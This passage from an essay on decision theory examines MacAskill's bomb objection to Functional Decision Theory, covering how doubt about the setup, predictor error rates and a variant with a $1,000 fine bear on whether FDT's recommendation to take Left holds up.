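The updating version recommends Left to an agent who was sure it would take Right, because that agent still trusts the description. It recommends Right to an agent who was sure it would take Left, because that agent suspects it is in a look-alike situation.

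This makes it hard for an agent who follows the updating version to predict itself. If it expects to take Left, it can work out that it will take Right on seeing a bomb. If it then expects to take Right, it can work out that it will take Left. The only consistent forecast is a 1-in-10,000 chance of taking Right, which gives both boxes an expected cost of about $100. But the agent then has no reason to prefer either box, so it has no reason to take Right with exactly that probability.

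The trouble arises only when the policy version recommends Left. If m is above 1 in 100,000, both versions recommend Right whatever the agent expects of itself. The trouble also depends heavily on how much the agent doubts the setup. With m at zero, the chance of a genuine predictor error could still flip the recommendation, but only for agents who gave themselves less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of taking Right. With m at 10⁻⁷, the recommendation flips for any agent more than 99% sure that it will take Left.

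Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar-sounding objection about Newcomb's problem. Why doesn't an FDT agent take both boxes if it is almost certain that it will take only one, and therefore that box B is full? They reply that when the agent imagines taking both, it imagines its procedure giving a different output, and then box B would probably be empty. This works because the agent's confidence that the box is full depends on its own expected output. It doesn't help the updating agent in the bomb problem, whose 1-in-1,000 doubt is about how somebody set up the situation and would remain even if the agent imagined a different output.

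They also criticise EDT for leaving an agent "at the mercy of her priors", because her expectations about herself can determine her choice. In their example, an agent can take either $1 or $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If that happens, it will need a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent who is nearly certain that it will take $1 regards taking $100 as a sign of a cosmic ray. It therefore expects to lose $900 overall by taking $100, so it takes the $1. The updating version of FDT also lets the agent's forecast of its own choice affect what it does, but a confident forecast leads the updating agent to choose differently from what it predicted, whereas the EDT agent chooses as it predicted.

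An agent using the updating version would also want to prevent itself from following that version. If it will take Right on seeing a bomb and the predictor knows this, it should expect to pay $100. If it could bind itself to Left before she made her prediction, its expected cost would fall to one cent when m is 10⁻⁹, so it should be willing to pay up to $99.99 to do so.

The instability results from three assumptions: the agent has a definite forecast of its own choice, its policy doesn't affect the chance of a look-alike situation, and it keeps its revised doubt about the setup while letting the prediction vary with its output. The formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper avoids the instability because it doesn't revise the agent's probabilities when the agent sees the bomb. The stricter kind of updating also avoids it, but only by giving up the case for Left.

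### Mistakes in weighing the doubt

The policy comparison is made before the agent looks, so it should use the probability from before the agent looks. With m at 10⁻⁹, a convinced Left-taker has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing a bomb, so the $10 million loss counts for one cent. A common mistake is to use the probability from after the agent has looked. On seeing a bomb, the agent should be almost certain that it is in a look-alike situation, but if we therefore replaced m with 1 in the policy comparison, Left would seem to cost $10 million and FDT would seem to recommend Right.

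The reverse substitution is just as misleading. If the convinced Left-taker is looking at a real bomb, taking Left carries a far higher chance of burning than one in a billion, let alone one in a trillion trillion. Those figures apply before the agent looks, so a defender of FDT can use them to justify the policy, but not to reassure the agent that it will survive.

An agent can also easily count the same doubt twice. Suppose it thinks there is a 6-in-100,000 chance that the predictor errs once in ten cases. This gives a Left-taker an extra 6-in-a-million chance of meeting a bomb, at an average cost of $60, so FDT still recommends Left. If the agent raises ε to allow for this and also includes the unreliable predictor in m, it counts the $60 twice and wrongly switches to Right because the cost appears to be $120.

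Double counting can also favour Left. The policy version of the argument already includes the fact that a simulation of a Left-taker would output "Left", so an agent who accepts it shouldn't treat the possibility of being the simulation as a further reason to take Left. Similarly, an updating agent who has raised its doubt about the setup to 1 in 1,000 on seeing the bomb shouldn't raise it again because of the same bomb.

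Finally, people sometimes treat any doubt about the story as a reason to take Left. One commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argued that the agent should ignore the note because the predictor is dead and can't explain what she meant by it. The commenter concluded that Left offers the same trillion-trillion-to-one chance of survival and saves the fee. But the boxes are open, so the agent can see the bomb without reading the note, and an agent who takes Left will burn if the bomb is real, even if the note is a lie. Another participant replied that the note isn't essential to the problem and that glass windows in the boxes would do just as well.

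## Judging whether doubt about the setup answers the objection

An agent firmly set on taking Left who sees the bomb should think it far more likely that it has misread its situation than that the predictor has erred. FDT's defenders could therefore reply to MacAskill that no sensible agent would believe it was in the case he describes, so it doesn't matter what FDT recommends there.

Doubt about the setup doesn't by itself justify recommending Left, because an agent can doubt everything it has heard about the predictor and still be looking at a real bomb. If its doubt was large enough before it looked, FDT recommends Right, and MacAskill's objection doesn't apply. If its doubt was small, the policy version of FDT recommends Left even if the agent now suspects that somebody planted the bomb out of malice. An agent that follows this recommendation burns if its suspicion is correct. A defender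 who still recommends Left therefore has to argue that the case shouldn't count against a decision theory at all.

### How to put an agent in front of a bomb

Abram Demski argues for something like this in his comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that MacAskill describes the problem from the position of an agent who already knows about the bomb. Demski wants to judge the choice from an earlier position, and he admits that this might look like an unprincipled refusal to engage with the problem as stated. He defends it with his rule that a decision problem needs a *construction*, a predictable way of putting agents into it. He would judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction.

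An experimenter who sets up the bomb problem honestly needs about 10²⁴ attempts to confront one Left-taker with a bomb, and in nearly all of them the Left-taker saves $100. If the experimenter instead planted a bomb for everybody and lied about the prediction, an agent who knew this would take Right under FDT too. With a perfect predictor, an experimenter cannot honestly confront a Left-taker with a bomb at all. Demski thinks this kind of breakdown can count in a theory's favour, because the theory has made a bad situation impossible for its followers.

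The rule stops critics from quoting an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ and then writing as if agents who take Left ordinarily face a bomb. But it doesn't exclude MacAskill's case, because the honest construction exists, however wasteful it is. MacAskill can accept that every decision problem needs a construction and still ask what the one unlucky agent should do once it faces the bomb. Demski's answer follows only if we score that agent's choice by the average over all 10²⁴ attempts, and the two sides disagree about whether we should.

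His remark that FDT "rejects" problems whose own descriptions make them improbable has the same limitation, because the low weight comes entirely from the stated error rate. If the predictor erred one time in 20, the unlucky agent would get a twentieth of the weight.

### Refusing the assumption

In the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one defender of FDT said that when someone asks him to assume he sees a bomb, the correct response is to assume he doesn't. He would take Left, so an accurate predictor would have put no bomb there. He added, half in jest, that people are allowed to deny anything with a probability as low as one in a million trillion.

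This is an excellent forecast of what he will see, but the question was what he would do if he saw a bomb. The predictor has to answer the same question before she can decide whether to plant one, and the argument for Left depends on her getting it right. An FDT agent therefore can't dismiss the question, since the answer determines whether it has to pay $100. Another defender in the thread compared it to asking how someone would react if the sky turned green, but that question has an answer even though the sky is blue.

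The first defender did answer it. He expected critics to raise the error rate to something reasonable, and he conceded that he would still take the bomb. His argument then no longer relied on disbelief. He asked readers to imagine that a die roll, which they can't see, selects one of three games with equal probability:

| Game | Pay for "low" | Pay for "middle" | Pay for "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
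| Lowball | $5 | $4 | $0 |
| Highball | $0 | $4 | $5 |
| Extremeball | $5 | $4 | $5 |

"Middle" pays $4 whatever the die shows, while "low" and "high" each pay $3.33 on average. A player should choose "middle", even though it isn't the best choice in any of the three games. So an act can be rational even when the player knows that somebody with full information would see it as a mistake.

This is true, but the player doesn't know which game it is. A player who knew the game was highball should choose "high" and take the $5. MacAskill's agent has looked into the box, and MacAskill objects that FDT still recommends the choice that was best before the agent looked.

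MacAskill writes that FDT tells the agent to take Left "in the full knowledge" that the agent will burn. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, denies that the agent has this knowledge. The post compares his case to waking up in one of two identical white rooms after a fair coin toss. The box in the room holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking it is worth $4,950 on average. According to the post, it makes no sense to ask whether one should take the box if the coin landed tails, because nobody in the room can tell how it landed. The post argues that an agent who sees a bomb likewise can't tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation.

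This works only for predictors whose simulations could be mistaken for the agent, and FDT's case for Left doesn't depend on a simulation. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues similarly in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that if we stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, a conscious agent knows that it is real.

### Holding the agent's beliefs fixed

MacAskill can answer the doubt without treating the predictor's error rate as certain, because he thinks a principle for near-certainty would serve him as well as Guaranteed Payoffs. Under such a principle, the agent only needs to be nearly certain of what the boxes contain. An agent who is 99% sure that the bomb is real, and who counts death as a $10 million loss, expects to lose $9.9 million by taking the box with the bomb and $100 by taking the other.

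The July 2026 rewrite with the glitter bomb goes further, although its author thinks an agent should commit itself to Left. In a footnote, he grants that anyone who met such an unlikely scene in real life should rethink all their assumptions and seriously wonder whether they had gone mad. But the problem is hypothetical and fixes what the agent believes, so he writes the story as if this response never occurs to the agent. He also suggests that readers who can't imagine dying for a policy should substitute a milder loss.

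In *The Least Convenient Possible World* (2009), Scott Alexander gave a general argument for accepting a thought experiment's stipulations. He had asked a friend whether a doctor may kill a healthy traveller to save ten patients who each need a different organ. The friend said no, because the patients' bodies would probably reject the organs. This is medically sound but avoids the moral question, so Alexander asked what the doctor should do if every organ were compatible. He argued that people who reject a thought experiment on a technicality should imagine the version in which the technicality doesn't apply and see whether their answer changes.

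Anyone who answers MacAskill by doubting the predictor is in the friend's position. It is less obvious which world is the least convenient one for FDT. An agent with good reason to believe everything in the story is a worse case for FDT than an agent who believes in the 10⁻²⁴ error rate whatever it sees. The second agent would be unreasonable, and a critic gains little by showing that FDT gives such an agent strange advice.

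Another reason to look for a believable version is that readers don't always accept the premises of a thought experiment. Ryazanov and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, using trolley-style moral dilemmas in seven studies with 968 participants. Even when told outright what an action would lead to, participants substituted their own estimates of how likely that outcome was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments.

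Those dilemmas were about harming some people to save others, so the results may not carry over to predictors and boxes. If they do, the same effect could distort reactions to the bomb in either direction. A reader who replaces the error rate of 10⁻²⁴ with one in a thousand will think the policy of taking Left reckless, since with a $10 million loss it would cost $10,000 on average. FDT also recommends against taking Left at that error rate, so this reaction is not an objection to FDT. A reader who half suspects that the bomb is fake will find taking Left less shocking than MacAskill intended.

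### Whether a rare case can refute a theory

Bentham's Bulldog writes of the bomb, "The fact that this case is rare doesn't matter!" A commenter on the essay disagreed and invented "Lottery Decision Theory" as a comparison. Suppose a ticket costs $100 and has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of winning $1 million. Buying it is a terrible idea because the average prize is $10⁻¹⁸, but it looks wise in a story where the ticket happens to win. The commenter thought that MacAskill's story made FDT look bad in a similar way, by picking the one case in which someone following it is unlucky.

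Bentham's Bulldog replied that a theory of rational choice has to give the right answer in every case, so a single wrong answer refutes it. A sensible bet can lose, so a bad outcome doesn't show that the answer was wrong. Another participant pointed out that the analogy fails because the buyer doesn't know that the ticket will win, whereas the agent can see the bomb. If the buyer did know, buying the ticket would be the right decision.

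The critics are right that rarity doesn't make an answer correct. A calculator that gives a wrong sum for one pair of numbers in a trillion trillion does not compute addition. Rarity matters a great deal to someone choosing which calculator to buy or which disposition to have, but it doesn't show whether the answer in the rare case is right or wrong. FDT's defenders think that Left is the correct answer for the agent who sees the bomb, and to test that we need a case that is neither rare nor hard to believe.

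### A $1,000 fine and a predictor who errs one time in 20

Replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine provides such a case, especially if the predictor is also less accurate. One commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* proposed the fine and was willing to lower the predictor's accuracy too. Suppose Left is either empty or holds a bill for $1,000, which whoever takes the box must pay. Right still costs $100. The predictor forecasts what each person would do on seeing the bill, and she is wrong about 5% of Left-takers and 5% of Right-takers.

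With these stakes the flip point is about 9%, so FDT recommends Left. Among 1,000 Left-takers, 950 find an empty box and pay nothing. The other 50 find the bill, take it and pay $50,000 in total. Among 1,000 Right-takers, 950 pay $100 each, or $95,000 in total, and the other 50 take an empty box for free. As a group, the Left-takers pay $45,000 less, but one in 20 of them knowingly takes a $1,000 bill when the other box costs $100.

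Those 50 people have no particular reason to think they have misread their situation. Suppose they thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that they were misinformed, and that being misinformed would produce a bill one time in ten. A genuine error would then be 500,000 times as likely as a misreading. Even if they started with a 1% chance of being misinformed, an error would be about 50 times as likely.

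They don't need superhuman self-knowledge either. Someone who was 99% sure of taking Left and then sees the bill should think there is an 84% chance that the predictor erred and a 16% chance that they will take Right after all. With MacAskill's predictor, an equally confident agent should be almost certain that it will take Right.

Doubts about the setup do little to change the recommendation. Suppose that, with probability m, somebody has put a bill in Left regardless of the person's policy. The Left-taking policy then costs 1,000m + 50(1 − m) dollars on average, and the Right-taking policy costs 100m + 95(1 − m) dollars. The Left-taking policy remains cheaper if m is below about 4.8%. At m = 1%, it costs $59.50 on average, and the Right-taking policy costs $95.05.

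The error rate is also not hard to establish. If a tester checks 200 predictions about Left-takers and finds ten mistakes, the estimate is 5% with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Even two standard errors above the estimate, the rate is about 8%, which is below the flip point. The case also satisfies Demski's rule, because an experimenter who recruits 1,000 Left-takers can reliably present about 50 of them with a bill.

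The reply "I would not believe I was in this case" is therefore unavailable here, and the objection still applies. A person who sees the bill knows what each box will cost. Guaranteed Payoffs requires taking Right, while FDT recommends taking Left, which costs $900 more. Many readers will probably mind this less than the burning, but MacAskill's principle rules out knowingly choosing the worse of two outcomes, whether the difference is $900 or a life.

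### What the extreme numbers had added

MacAskill presumably chose the bomb to make the mistake vivid, since a slow death is more memorable than a $900 mistake. But with a fee of only $100, FDT recommends risking a terrible loss only if the predictor is very accurate, and a worse loss requires a more accurate predictor. That makes it harder for a convinced Left-taker to believe that the predictor has erred.

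The table assumes a one-in-ten-million chance of meeting the bomb or the bill for some reason unrelated to the agent's policy. It gives the largest loss at which the policy version still recommends Left, and the odds that a convinced Left-taker who meets that loss should give to a genuine error over a misreading:

| Error rate | Largest loss at which FDT recommends Left | Odds of a genuine error |
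|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,900 | 500,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about $100,000 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 1 in a million | about $91 million | 10 to 1 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | about $1 billion | 1 to 10¹⁷ |

Improving the predictor from one error in a million to one in a trillion trillion raises the largest loss only about elevenfold, because by then most of the danger comes from the setup and hardly any from the predictor's mistakes. But it turns a case that the agent should probably believe into one that it should almost certainly disbelieve. MacAskill's choice of the lower error rate therefore strengthened his objection very little and gave his opponents a reason to doubt the case.

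The objection could have kept the bomb and used different numbers. Suppose the predictor errs once in a million cases and we value death at the official $14.2 million. Taking Left then costs about $15.60 on average, including the doubt about the setup, and FDT recommends that policy. An agent who is convinced it will take Left and then sees a bomb should think it ten times as likely that the predictor erred as that the bomb is there for some other reason, and FDT still recommends taking Left and burning. This version is still demanding, because the agent has to be sure of its own choice to within about one in a million.

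More generally, let m again be the probability of meeting a real bomb whatever the agent's policy. FDT recommends Left only if the sum of m and the error rate is below about c / D, the ratio of the fee to the loss. If m is less than half of c / D, a critic can always choose an error rate above m that is still low enough for FDT to recommend Left. A convinced Left-taker who sees a bomb should then blame the predictor. If m is above c / D, FDT recommends Right and the critic has nothing to object to at those stakes, but the critic can lower them until FDT recommends Left again, as the $1,000 fine does. A defender can rely on disbelief only in the narrow range where m is between half of c / D and c / D. The blackmail case from Schwarz, with ruin valued at $100,000, is a milder example. FDT refuses to pay $1 to a blackmailer who strikes committed refusers by mistake once in 200,000 cases, and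 such a blackmailer would be remarkable but not incredible.

### Fear of tiny risks

The commenter who suggested the fine wanted to remove a bias that he thought would stop most people from pressing the $100 button with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of death. He offered no evidence that they would refuse, but he concluded that MacAskill's case makes FDT look bad by exploiting the same bias.

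The button case is useful because it involves no predictor. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend pressing the button, because the risk, priced at the official value of a death, comes to far less than a cent. Someone who believes the odds and still refuses disagrees with all three theories. If that person also dislikes FDT's advice about the bomb, predictors may not be the reason.

But fear of tiny risks can't be the whole explanation, because the agent in front of the bomb faces certain death if it takes Left. Before seeing the bomb, people might reject a policy of taking Left because of this bias, but MacAskill objects to the act of taking Left after seeing it.

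A small change to the button separates the two reactions. Suppose that after the press, a screen shows whether it is fatal, and the presser can then pay $100 to cancel it. If nobody predicted the presser's response, all three theories recommend cancelling a fatal press. Now suppose that the machine's builder predicted the response, and almost always made the press fatal for people who would cancel, and almost never for people who wouldn't. This is the bomb problem again, and FDT now recommends letting the fatal press go ahead. Somebody who is happy to press the original button but would cancel here has the same objection as MacAskill, rather than a fear of tiny risks.

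The $1,000 fine removes this fear too. A button that pays $100 and has a 5% chance of costing $1,000 is worth $50 on average, and most people are used to weighing risks of that size.

### When the costly act is common

In other cases, FDT's followers routinely face the harmful choice. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates each person and predicts whether, thirty years after waking, they would painfully cut off their own leg for no benefit. She wakes only those she predicts would do it.

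Of 1,000 people who would cut off the leg, 999 wake up, and all 999 cut it off thirty years later. Of 1,000 who would refuse, one wakes up and keeps both legs. FDT recommends cutting as long as losing the leg is less than about 99.9% as bad as never waking. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because cutting can't make a person who is already awake any more likely to have woken up. A person about to cut has no grounds for saying that this situation would never happen to them, since it happens to nearly everyone with their policy.

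These people got something in return, because they would probably still be asleep if they had been the kind to refuse, but the fined Left-takers get nothing for their $1,000. The commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* described a bet in which the loser also gets nothing, though he meant it as an argument for FDT. A good predictor offers a fair coin toss and stakes $2 against the agent's $1. After the toss, the loser can pay or back out. The predictor pays only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after losing, and the bet has no effect on the rest of the agent's life.

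An agent who loses the toss can pay $1 or keep it, and one that follows Guaranteed Payoffs keeps it. The predictor foresees this and never pays such an agent, so the bet is worth nothing to it. With an accurate predictor, an agent who pays its losses wins $2 half the time and loses $1 half the time, gaining 50 cents on average. The FDT agent knowingly hands over a dollar for nothing in half of these bets, so the situation is not hard to believe.

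Several other commenters made the same point with *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a standard case in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him $1,000 in town. Once safely in town, a traveller who follows Guaranteed Payoffs keeps the money. The commenters concluded that the principle is unsound, because the driver would predict this and leave its followers to die in the desert.

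Neither example forces MacAskill to give up his principle. He thinks we should evaluate acts and kinds of agent separately, so it can be best to be someone who pays and still irrational to pay. He would presumably say of the fine that being a Left-taker saves a person $45 on average, but that a Left-taker who finds the bill and takes it acts irrationally and wastes $900.
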